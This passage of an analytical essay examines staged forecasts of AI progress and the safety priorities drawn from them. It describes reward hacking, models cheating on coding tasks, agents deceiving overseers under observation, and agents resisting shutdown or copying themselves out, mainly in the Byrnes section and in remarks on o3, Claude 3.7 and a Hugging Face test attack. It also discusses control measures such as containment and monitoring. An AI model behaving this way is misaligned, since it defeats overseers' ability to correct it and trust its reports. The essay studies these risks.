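There is better evidence of a break in 2024. Epoch AI picked out the 17 record-setting models among 149 from December 2021 to December 2025, and tested thousands of possible break dates. In the best fit, the index rose 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is about 85% faster (Epoch's summary gives 90%). Two lines fitted the records better than one, even after a penalty for the extra parameters.

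The estimate is imprecise, though. Its 90% interval runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. That whole date range is before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. This may be partly because Epoch AI required the two lines to meet at the break. If scores jumped in September 2024, the fit would tend to move the break earlier to accommodate the jump. Epoch AI also did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth exponential curve in this analysis.

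Epoch AI made that kind of comparison in April 2026, fitting eight curves to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, including the index, a pair of separate lines predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. But for any one measure, several curves that speed up without a break also predicted well. There was no acceleration on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. I think there is strong evidence that progress in mathematics and programming accelerated, but weaker evidence that the acceleration came as a sharp break.

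In a newer analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found a trend of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The non-reasoning trend runs up to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, more than five months after the first reasoning models. If training method marks the boundary, the two stages overlapped for those months.

The distance between two scores on an index like this also depends partly on the statistical model behind it, so a ten-point gain at the bottom of the scale may not represent the same improvement as a ten-point gain at the top. A bend in the line could therefore come partly from the way the index combines its tests.

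### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures AI ability in a more familiar unit, time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes in half its attempts. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Kwa and colleagues thought growth might have accelerated since 2024.

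In January 2026 METR (2026) repeated the calculation with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time depends on both the starting year and the set of tasks:

| Trend measured since | Old tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates for models from before 2023 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year with a doubling time of 196 days, and about 17-fold with one of 89 days. If one stage begins when AI can do a task that takes a person a working day (8 hours) and the next when it can do one that takes a working week (40 hours), the stages begin about 15 months apart on the slower trend and about seven months apart on the faster one.

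The shrinking doubling times could reflect a break around 2024 or a gradual speedup, since either would make the doubling time shorter when measured from a later starting year. Part of the difference comes from the measurement. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days when METR changed its tasks and estimated fewer models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

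The measure is also least reliable for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take people eight hours or longer, METR had timed people on only five. The 89-day figure also predates METR's March 2026 correction of a mistake in its calculations. Since May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Nearly all the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any given job.

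A second break may have followed in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz concedes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model and no lasting change in speed, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

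METR was more cautious. The acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Infobae reported that progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more dramatic. Outsiders can't settle this because they don't have data on the unreleased models.

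### Which stage was 2026?

In July 2025 the best AI score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Meanwhile only about 22% of American firms were using AI, up from 18% eight months earlier, according to Census figures discussed in the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

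These numbers don't contradict each other. One is the best result of a single model on 43 problems, and the other is the share of firms that use AI at all. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect such a gap. Developers sometimes improve a model's benchmark scores in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real work, and people need time to fit AI into what they do. These reasons have different implications for a staged account. The mathematics score exaggerates how capable AI has become if the first reason matters more, but if the second does, the capability is already here and its effects on society are still to come.

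Mukobi's suggested dates put 2026 in the human-level phase. That label is defensible as an average, but it understates AI's ability in competition-style mathematics and is of little use for describing the 78% of firms that did not use AI. The year was well into the era of reasoning models if stages are defined by training method, but if they are defined by AI's share of research, it belongs to a stage when AI mostly assisted people, even at Anthropic.

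I don't think 2026 belongs to one stage, and the most useful label depends on the risk. One person with access to one very capable model might be enough to cause a catastrophe, so for misuse, the capability of the best available systems matters far more than how many firms have adopted them. Widespread job losses need widespread use, so the 22% figure is more informative about that risk than any mathematics score. The risk that AI research outpaces people's ability to supervise it depends on what happens inside a few companies, and could become serious while most firms still use no AI.

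### When a blurred boundary is good enough

Defenders of staged accounts can reply that most useful boundaries are blurred. Even Kuznets, who criticized Rostow, adopted the working assumption in his Nobel lecture that modern economic growth was a distinct epoch that began in the late eighteenth century, without settling whether such epochs can be identified and dated in general. The reply is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody can name the day a stage began, but it doesn't answer Kuznets's original objection, which was about failing to say what is different about the new stage.

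The reply also works only if the stages are long compared with the uncertainty about when one ends and the next begins. Epoch AI's interval for the date of the 2024 break is about 17 months wide, even though it had more than a year of later data. Shlegeris assumed a midgame of four more years, and his plan could still work with an error of that size. The reader who answered Mukobi expected the moderately superhuman phase to last between one and eight months. If that is right, the phase could end before anyone had established that it had begun.

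Finally, a boundary written into law has to be sharper than one a researcher uses for planning. Infobae reported that METR's overall range for the acceleration at Anthropic was 1.3 to 3 times. If a law required new safeguards once the pace of progress had doubled, a regulator and a company could read the same estimate and disagree about whether the requirement applied. A lower threshold could avoid some of these disputes, but it would sometimes impose safeguards before they were needed.

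## Why the problem would change, and whether the order is fixed

A boundary between stages matters for safety only if the danger changes when AI systems cross it. Staged accounts rely on three mechanisms for that change, often without specifying which. A new capability can make a new harm possible, a safeguard that used to work can stop working, or an old problem can go away because products that have it don't sell.

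Amodei's testimony relies mainly on new capability, specifically a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Researchers can check this mechanism fairly directly by testing whether a model has the capability. A newly possible harm becomes the dominant problem only if it is worse or more urgent than the existing ones.

The failure of a safeguard is harder to predict. Suppose a company has an employee approve every action an AI agent proposes. That works while the employee understands the proposals and has time to read them. A better agent could make the safeguard fail just by proposing actions faster than the employee can read them, without gaining any ability that looks dangerous in a test. To predict the failure, a forecaster has to know why the safeguard works now and whether that reason will last.

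Commercial pressure can remove a problem. Customers dislike a coding assistant that claims to have fixed a bug when it hasn't, so its developer has good reason to correct this behavior. Another problem then becomes the main one, even if it hasn't got worse. But customers only press a developer to fix faults they notice and care about, which may leave out harm to other people and anything an AI system conceals.

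These mechanisms can also interact badly. If companies keep removing the faults that customers see, a safeguard may look strongest shortly before it fails. An argument about reinforcement learning in 2025 depended largely on that possibility.

### From human data to experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton divide AI into three eras according to what systems learn from. Both are leading researchers in reinforcement learning, and the text is a preprint of a chapter for an MIT Press book.

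In the era of simulation, programs learned by trial and error inside games and other closed worlds with a clear score. They matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, chess and poker, but the approach didn't carry over to open-ended problems where nobody can define the score exactly. In the era of human data, developers trained language models on huge amounts of text and refined them with people's examples and preferences. These models can do far more kinds of task than the game-playing programs could, but Silver and Sutton think imitation alone probably can't take them beyond what people already know in many important fields, and that the best human data will soon run out. In the era of experience, they expect agents to learn mostly from data the agents generate by acting and observing what happens.

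Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof-checking system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A proof checker gives an unusually clear signal of success, so AlphaProof is better evidence about mathematics than about health advice or climate policy, two other uses they have in mind.

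They expect the new agents to differ from chatbots in four ways. The agents will learn continuously over months or years instead of in short conversations. They will act on the world through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through text. They will plan by predicting the effects of their actions, and may reason in ways that don't resemble human language. Their rewards will come from the environment.

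The change in rewards matters most for safety. Developers of language models usually have people judge an answer before anyone knows its consequences. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" and think it limits what an agent can learn, because the agent can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They would instead use "grounded" rewards, which measure the effects of an action. A health assistant might earn reward from the user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a science agent from measured levels of carbon dioxide. People can still supply grounded rewards, for example by tasting a cake and reporting that it was good, rather than approving the recipe in advance as an expert might.

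An agent that pursued one such signal would be hard to direct towards whatever its user happened to want, so Silver and Sutton sketch a way of letting users adjust the reward. In a simplified version, suppose the agent can measure signals s₁ to sₙ, such as steps walked and hours slept. Its reward is

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where the weights w₁ to wₙ reflect the user's goal. The agent looks for behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Meanwhile a second process adjusts the weights to raise U, the satisfaction the user reports. If someone who asked to get fitter complains of exhaustion, the weight on steps might fall and the weight on sleep rise. Silver and Sutton would use a neural network rather than a simple sum, and call the whole arrangement bi-level optimisation. They hope that it would let a small amount of human feedback guide a large amount of independent learning.

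Silver and Sutton expect some loss of safety. Agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. Both changes would weaken an existing safeguard. Silver and Sutton also mention job losses and a greater risk of misuse.

Silver and Sutton also expect three benefits. First, an agent that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, for example if hardware breaks or people show distress at what it is doing. Second, developers and users can often correct a badly chosen reward gradually. In the standard example of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, signs of human concern would change the reward before the AI consumed the Earth. Silver and Sutton add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. Third, learning from the physical world takes time, for example when a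 new drug has to go through trials, and this may slow AI self-improvement.

That constraint is probably weakest in AI research, where speed would matter most. Many experiments on software need no physical trial, and AlphaProof made its 100 million proofs entirely on computers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks AI's need for large amounts of data is a smaller obstacle in AI research than elsewhere, because its researchers can generate the data (interview in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

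### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on aligning reinforcement learning agents, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way. But he argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the reward scheme would produce agents that don't care whether people live or die.

His argument starts from two familiar faults. In specification gaming, an agent earns reward for something its designers didn't want. A boat in the computer game *Coast Runners* scored points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the race. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent ends up wanting something other than the reward, because it judges plans by a learned estimate of their value, which can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, many people avoid an addictive drug that their brains would find highly rewarding, because they don't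 want to become addicted. Designers can correct a bad estimate after the agent acts on it, but by then the agent may have copied itself to another computer.

Developers manage both faults today with what Byrnes calls the usual agent debugging loop. They train an agent, watch what it does, and if they don't like it, turn the agent off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. He expects this to keep working, and making money, for quite a while. It will fail when an agent plans well enough to work around its developers' intervention as it would any other obstacle, much as a person packs a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed. Such an agent might behave well under observation while it gathers resources elsewhere. Earlier and clumsier attempts at deception could serve as a warning, but Byrnes thinks developers would just train those away and believe they had fixed the problem.

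He then applies this to the reward scheme, where an agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for a Spanish exam result could bribe the examiner. Byrnes thinks no choice of weights would make the scheme safe, because a capable enough agent can exploit every signal in the sum, including U, the user's satisfaction. The agent can raise U by serving the user well, but also by forcing the user to report being happy.

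In the paperclip example, Silver and Sutton assume that people will notice the problem in time and that the agent will let their complaint change its goal. Byrnes denies that a very capable agent would allow this, and the chapter gives no argument that it would, so on this point his objection succeeds against the scheme as written. Silver had, however, said on a podcast that he did not claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained.

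One possible fix is to reward only short-term results, so that an agent has less to gain from seizing power. Byrnes thinks this might work, but the new agents would lose the long-term planning that makes them attractive. He notes that Google DeepMind, where Silver worked, has also studied a training technique called MONA, whose developers want agents to avoid effective strategies that people can't understand. Silver and Sutton consider such strategies an advantage.

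### Why an eased problem might return

Byrnes thinks that the apparent kindness of today's chatbots, by contrast, can mostly be taken at face value, because of how developers train them. A language model trained on text in which people often write a certain word in a certain context learns to write that word there too. It therefore picks up many human habits, including decent ones, without needing a motive for them.

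An agent that learns from rewards doesn't pick up such habits by watching people. If it sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queueing leads to ice cream. That gives it a reason to queue only if it already wants ice cream. Similarly, it could learn everything about how people are kind to each other and still have no wish to be kind. Most people have that wish, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives. He thinks developers might one day build something similar into an agent's reward, but says nobody yet knows how those drives work.

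If he is right, misalignment could ease while systems learn most of their behaviour from human text, then return when they learn most of it from rewards. Human text would have been an unintended safeguard. The good record of language models, however long, would then be little evidence of how their successors will behave.

The evidence for this is still thin. Byrnes pointed to a small but growing amount of callous behaviour in the reasoning models of early 2025, which were trained with more reinforcement learning than earlier models. This fits his argument, but he gave examples and did not measure a trend. His prediction also concerns agents that get all or nearly all of their behaviour from reinforcement learning. Developers who keep adding reinforcement learning to a language model are building something in between, and neither Byrnes nor Silver and Sutton show how much of what the model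 learned from humans would remain.

### Would commercial pressure solve it?

One commenter on the essay argued that developers may have to solve specification gaming before they can build extremely capable systems. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could become superhuman because the rules of those games leave almost nothing to exploit, but most valuable work is messier. The commenter imagined a company that sets a million AI researchers to automate their own work and gets back papers that look good but are wrong. In that scenario, progress would stall until someone found a lasting fix, which would also help with alignment.

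Byrnes answered that developers have an easy workaround. They could give someone a reward button and tell them to press it only when they are sure the work succeeded. For example, the owner of an agent could ask it to earn a billion dollars and press the button after the money had arrived and been checked. The reader objected that keeping a person involved would destroy most of the value of automation. Byrnes replied that the person only has to judge the result, and that people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The arrangement would work until the agent could take control of the button.

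That reply is convincing for products whose results a buyer can check. As Byrnes himself says, it is much less reassuring about alignment research, where the agent would earn its reward by persuading people. Researchers have argued about alignment for years without agreeing on which arguments are sound. The reader thought that checking a solution is, in many fields, much easier than finding one, and called this the main disagreement between the two.

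A commenter in another thread asked at what level of capability the usual fixes would fail. If they fail only after AI has become better than people at AI research, there may be time to use AI on the alignment problem first. If they fail before AI can automate AI research, companies will have to invest in alignment to make further progress. The dangerous case is in between, when AI can automate AI research but can't yet be trusted with alignment research. Someone else doubted that companies would learn from early failures, since they keep releasing systems that are predictably unsafe.

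Commercial pressure will probably remove many faults that spoil a product. Byrnes expected companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model very soon, without any new ideas. Even if they did, this would be weak evidence that they could correct a fault that stays hidden while the product works. A forecaster who expects the market to fix misalignment has to explain how buyers would notice it.

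### Different orders in different fields

AI might overtake people at different times in different fields, including AI research and alignment research. We can divide this shift within a field into three periods. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, though AI may start to help a little. In the mixed or "cyborg" period, people and AI have different strengths, so a team of both does better than either alone. In the AI period, people add nothing useful or even make the results worse.

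Chess and Go have been through all three periods, entering the cyborg period and then leaving it. Programming, trading and visual art entered the cyborg period later. Some fields may pass through it very quickly or skip it, and others may never leave it.

The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of fields. If each of n fields goes through two transitions in a fixed order, and no two transitions happen at the same time, there are (2n)!/2ⁿ possible sequences. Four fields, such as AI research, alignment research, persuasion and coordination between people, already allow 2,520. Many of these are implausible, because progress in one field affects the others. For example, automated persuasion could make a line of research unpopular, and automated research could produce better tools for persuasion. Still, a list of four or five stages for AI as a whole describes only one family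 of the possible sequences, so its writer should explain why they chose it.

The order in which AI transforms different areas could matter a great deal. If it first transforms AI research and the spread of ideas, new ideologies could gain power quickly. Under their influence, governments might nationalise the leading laboratories, or people might come to believe that handing power to AI is virtuous. If AI first transforms manufacturing and coordination, people could use fairly narrow systems to negotiate limits on more powerful ones, and a large enough coalition might be able to enforce them. The same technologies arrive in both cases, but in the second people have better means of dealing with misalignment before it becomes severe.

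A cyborg period may be the best time to act on a field's problems, because human-AI teams can do more than people could before and can see more clearly what advanced AI will be like. Once AI dominates the field, people may no longer be able to change direction. But the teams' extra power could also help a small group take control or speed up dangerous work. The period could also be brief, which would favour people who had already practised working in such teams.

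### Which transformation comes first

Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Sourbut of Forethought draw practical advice from the order of events. For each of their three paths to AGI, they suggest different priorities:

| What comes first | What to prioritise |
| --- | --- |
| A breakthrough that sets off rapid self-improvement | Prepare to automate safety research; perhaps prepare a coordinated slowdown; leave most other changes until superintelligent help is available |
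| Rapid growth across the economy | Build technical and legal rules for agents of roughly human ability; keep power balanced between groups; help liberal governments stay relevant |
| Changes in how people learn, decide and coordinate | Prepare for ambitious coordination; find out which tools deserve trust; rely less on today's ways of making collective decisions |

Forethought thinks people give too much attention to the path on which a breakthrough comes first, partly because it is the easiest to picture. It argues that technology rarely advances in large jumps, and that existing AI systems seem close to ones that could transform other parts of life. But companies also influence what comes first by choosing what to automate. In the interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo complained that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much better to automate them last. His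 median estimate is that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. If he is right, the breakthrough path deserves more weight than Forethought gives it, even if technology usually advances smoothly.

To forecast the order, Forethought suggests asking what each transformation requires technically, who is investing in it, how long people would take to adopt it, whether one technology makes another more likely, and whether anyone is deliberately speeding it up. The forecast itself can change the answer to the last question. If funders conclude that better tools for coordination would make AGI safer, they can pay to have those tools built sooner. Vaintrob and her colleagues recommend this kind of effort because they think the breakthrough path is unusually dangerous and that people might be able to avoid it.

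Who gets a helpful technology matters as well as how early it arrives. A commenter on Lizka Vaintrob's forum post about the article pointed out that governments might get powerful forecasting and decision-making tools before the public does. An authoritarian government could use them to make its rule permanent without revealing that they existed. Vaintrob agreed that access matters. Another commenter hoped that defenders would have an advantage, because it is often easier to check whether a proposal concentrates power than to devise one that does so on purpose. That advantage shrinks when the people proposing it hide what they are doing.

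### Lengthening a stage on purpose

People may be able to change how long a stage lasts as well as what comes first. Mukobi briefly suggested that developers stay below a dangerous level of capability, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) presents a far more detailed version of this idea. The group, a nonprofit that earlier published the scenario AI 2027, describes *AI 2040* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether but believe a delay could leave the world ready for it.

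Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed some of the text, explains how the delay would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. The planners think the governments could find 98.5% of those. The chips would be moved to data centres that each side can inspect. From the early 2030s, companies would train more capable systems under a ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the governments would hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts, and AI systems of that level would work on alignment.

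The planners don't assume that expert-level AI will be aligned, so they rely mainly on keeping it in guarded data centres. Network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AI systems from rival companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. The planners think these safeguards could contain an AI as good as the best people but not a superintelligence, so the plan prolongs the stage in which the safeguards could still work.

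Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why companies couldn't simply fix faults as they appeared. She mentioned the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a security test. METR later investigated it. Kokotajlo answered that a misaligned agent might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so developers can't count on seeing each fault in time. Developers may also change their methods several times before they reach superintelligence, and have to stop and redo work each time. He doubts that even ten years would be enough for human researchers alone, but thinks a very large number of fast, aligned AI researchers might solve the problem in a few years.

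The delay would still be a time of extreme change. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid work. A citizens' dividend supports the rest. Governments would postpone the stage in which loss of control is most likely, but not mass unemployment. For several years, unemployment and the distribution of power might well be the main problems.

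A stage can also last too long. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why the delay can't go on for many decades. Arms control agreements break down. The last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia did, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might build a dangerous system in something over a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let a small laboratory do what now takes a huge data centre. Meanwhile the world would remain exposed to wars and pandemics that AI might help prevent.

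If the agreement collapsed, the next stage could be shorter than if there had never been one. Kokotajlo said that the world might by then have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, so a renewed race would go faster. To counter this, the plan calls for destroying the data centres built since the deal if the agreement fails. Governments would have to carry out that promise during a crisis, which makes it one of the least certain parts of the plan.

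If alignment remains unsolved, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely, according to Rodriguez and Cox, but the reasons for avoiding a long delay would still apply. After a decade or two, the two governments might have to choose between an agreement that was becoming unsafe and AI systems they still couldn't trust.

### A forecast that people can change

Rodriguez and Cox report that the planners put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under the plan. Lawfare reports that he has since changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. A date for superintelligence that depends on that decision may not look like a forecast.

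A forecast that depends on a choice can still be a prediction if the forecaster states the condition. AI 2040 gives two dates, 2030 without the agreement and 2040 with it. Each is a forecast of what would follow from a choice, and each could be wrong. If a doctor says that an infection will spread without antibiotics, and the patient takes them and recovers, the recovery doesn't refute the doctor's prediction.

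Combining the two dates into one loses most of the information. If p is the probability of the agreement, and we take both dates at face value, the average is 2030 + 10p. With p between 5% and 20%, that gives a date between the middle of 2030 and the start of 2032. But in the scenario, superintelligence arrives either earlier than that or much later, depending on what the two governments do.

Forecasters who want to inform a decision often leave that decision out of the forecast. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* leaves out any UK government policy intervention so that officials can test their own policies against the scenarios. It also states that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the future could move from one to another. Leaving out policy is a sensible way to make a baseline, but a reader who took the scenarios as predictions would be assuming that the government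 does nothing.

Forecasters might be able to predict the order in which problems would arise given a set of choices, but not the choices themselves. How much this matters depends on who is using the forecast. A researcher choosing a project has almost no influence over whether the United States and China reach an agreement, and can reasonably take the probability as given. The two governments can't, because the probability depends largely on what they decide.

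## From a forecast of stages to priorities for present work

What a researcher should work on now depends on the forecast of stages, but also on how long each remedy takes to develop and whether AI will soon make the same work easier.

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman turned an account of AI development in stages into an unusually detailed list of tasks for Anthropic or a similar developer. He offered it as his best guess and warned that most people at Anthropic would disagree with at least a few major points.

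He starts from seven assumptions. AI can reach broadly human level, and its important capabilities won't stop there. Transformative AI, which he defines by its ability to do remote work, will probably arrive this decade, in a world not wildly different from today's. It could speed up AI research enough to produce substantially superhuman systems within a few months or years. Powerful systems could be extraordinarily destructive if people deploy them carelessly, and many will be able to pursue large goals for long stretches largely on their own. Finally, developers will have to work to align these systems, and this will get harder as the systems become more powerful.

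Bowman claims only that each of these assumptions is plausible enough to plan around, not that any is certain. Much of the list of priorities doesn't depend on all seven. For example, a company with a dangerous model has to keep thieves from copying it whether or not superhuman systems follow within a year. A plan that did need all seven would be fragile. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be about 21%, though the assumptions are probably positively correlated, which would make that chance higher.

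### Three chapters

*The Checklist* has three chapters, which Bowman separates by the capability of the company's best models:

| Chapter | Best models | Level on Anthropic's scale | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: Preparation | Not yet transformative | ASL-2, ASL-3 or perhaps early ASL-4 | 19 |
| 2: Making the AI systems do our homework | Transformative, but not dramatically superhuman in most fields | ASL-4 | 6 |
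| 3: Life after transformative AI | Broadly superhuman | ASL-5 | None |

Most of the work falls in the first chapter, and much of it is preparation for the later ones. Bowman wants the company to largely solve alignment for early transformative AI. He thinks the company can tolerate some remaining risk at this stage, because it won't yet trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour before it led to a global catastrophe. The central research problem is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that people have trouble judging unaided.

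He also wants safeguards outside the model, such as automatic monitoring and human spot checks, that would prevent serious harm even if the model were trying to cause it. To test these safeguards, researchers would deliberately build simple misaligned systems and see whether those systems could get past them.

Another group of tasks would give outsiders reason to believe the company. Bowman wants its safety policy to pass what he calls the "LeCun Test", after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a rival adopted the policy and put someone in charge who thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense, the rival should still behave safely, or at least fail where everyone can see it. From ASL-4 onwards, Bowman doubts that anyone can specify the right tests in detail beforehand. The company would instead write a safety case, a report setting out the evidence that a system is safe in particular circumstances.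 Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model, might supply some of the best evidence.

The rest of the first chapter ranges from securing models against theft to preparing for a pause that could threaten the company's survival. Bowman says staying close to the frontier, subject to safety constraints, is perhaps the top priority because safety researchers need access to the newest technology. Staying close to the frontier also suits the company's business.

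In the second chapter, the company has to protect its models from the most capable state attackers, evaluate new systems almost constantly, and build AI tools that help people make high-stakes decisions. By the end of the chapter, it must also have "fully, perfectly solved" the core of alignment for substantially superhuman AI. Failing that, it must have solved a nearly as hard problem whose solution rules out a catastrophic loss of control, such as corrigibility (getting an AI system to let people correct it). Bowman expects AI researchers of roughly human ability to do much of this work.

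Bowman lists no tasks for the third chapter because he hopes the company will have none by then. It will probably have made its most important decisions already, and he wants institutions with democratic legitimacy to make the rest.

The list gives little indication of which problem dominates each stage. Bowman calls it a recurring open question whether the danger at ASL-3 and ASL-4 comes mainly from misuse, from misalignment, or more indirectly from research with both harmless and harmful uses. He can leave the question open partly because safeguards outside the model help against both a malicious user and a misaligned system. In his plan, the stages differ mainly in how serious the consequences of an error would be and in who can do the research.

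He also schedules several tasks a stage early. The company needs good tests for ASL-4 by the time it reaches ASL-3, and for ASL-5 by the time it reaches ASL-4, because a test takes many rounds of revision and the protections it triggers may take a long time to put in place. Protecting research secrets, which departing employees carry in their heads, may not matter much in the first chapter, but it is difficult and will probably matter in the second, so he would invest in it now "if only as practice".

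### If risk and capability come apart

Bowman admits his chapters assume that risk rises fairly predictably with capability. Anthropic defined its safety levels by the protection a model needs, so placing the first transformative models at ASL-4 is a forecast, not a matter of definition. He says he takes the list of goals more seriously than the division into chapters.

Models acquire skills unevenly, so one still well short of replacing remote workers could already need strong protections in what Bowman calls the preparation chapter. A company that timed its safety work by the chapters would add those protections too late. It could avoid this by tying each task to a test for the danger that task addresses. The chapters are still useful for deciding the order in which to develop those tests.

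A developer can also change what a level requires. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, complained that Anthropic had weakened its ASL-3 security requirement about a week before it announced ASL-3 protections. The company no longer had to protect against theft by employees with access to the systems that process its models. Anthropic called the change minor.

### When to have the strongest security

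The most detailed criticism under the essay came from a safety researcher who thought Bowman had scheduled the strongest security too late. For early transformative AI, Bowman asks for defences against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. Yet he expects models at about that level to become one of the most sought-after resources in history. The commenter wanted protection against even the best-resourced states as soon as AI made the people who improve AI software more than five times as productive. That would probably happen well before AI was broadly superhuman.

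Bowman's best reply is that ASL-4 security is "a rough upper limit" on what Anthropic could do without heavily interfering with its work. Going further might mean disconnecting computers from outside networks and restricting what most researchers can do. The commenter agreed that this would be a heavy burden, and that a fully disconnected company couldn't offer its model to the public. But the commenter expected national security to become a large concern at that point and commercial use to shrink greatly anyway.

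Both of them put the strongest security somewhere in the second chapter, but even a difference of months matters because Bowman thinks the chapter could end abruptly. If the security took two years to build and the chapter lasted one, a company that waited for the chapter to begin before starting would not finish in time. Bowman's reason for developing tests a level early applies equally well to security. The objection is therefore right about timing, although the company could meet it by starting this one task earlier.

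### Whether to build far superhuman systems

Bowman's plan prepares for substantially superhuman AI. The same commenter objected to this because they thought developers should plan not to build such AI until perhaps five years or more after transformative AI.

They would first build AI about as capable as the best human experts, and trustworthy enough for people to rely on its judgement even when they couldn't check it. These systems would then have more than three years to work out what to do next, which might include further delay. Meanwhile, people could use AI labour to make an international agreement easier to enforce, for example by improving satellite tracking of data centres. The commenter thought the United States government and its allies would have to enforce the delay together.

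Another reader doubted that the government could do so within five years, and asked why avoiding far superhuman AI was more important than avoiding transformative AI. The commenter replied that with substantial effort, people could probably keep the risk from AI of roughly human ability fairly low, though still not acceptably low. The commenter put that risk at about 25% even with only token effort, but thought far superhuman systems would be much more dangerous because people couldn't understand their actions.

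In Bowman's defence, a single developer can't make its rivals delay. If they carry on, somebody will need a way to align far superhuman systems, and the commenter agreed that research on this should continue. A long delay might well be safer if governments agreed to it. But even the AI Futures Project's planners thought their own version of such an agreement unlikely, and a developer that had prepared only for a long delay would be unprepared if governments didn't agree. Bowman does have the company prepare to pause, but he says much less about how it should use the time, which he could easily have added.

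The commenter's alternative also leaves open how to make expert-level AI trustworthy. When asked, the commenter admitted to having no amazing proposals and expected to rely mainly on a huge amount of AI-assisted research.

### The unexplained middle

Another critic found much the same gap in Bowman's second chapter. The critic compared the plan to a joke about gnomes who steal underpants and have a three-phase business plan in which the second phase is a row of question marks. Bowman tells developers to do the safety work carefully, but he doesn't explain how AI systems would solve alignment or why his list would be enough.

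Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* gives part of an answer. The title refers to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. In the approach it describes, a developer trains a model, then checks it in many largely independent ways, for example by examining its internals or trying to provoke bad behaviour. If the developer finds signs of misalignment, it looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier point in training and tries again. Once the signs stop appearing, the developer begins to release the model and continues to monitor it.

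The essay hypothesizes that this process will probably end after a fairly small number of rounds, and that the resulting model is then very likely to be aligned. The evidence so far is modest. In one early case, Anthropic found that partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 were cheating on coding tasks, and partly fixed the problem by adjusting the training. That fault was visible, so the case is weak evidence about a model that hides what it is doing.

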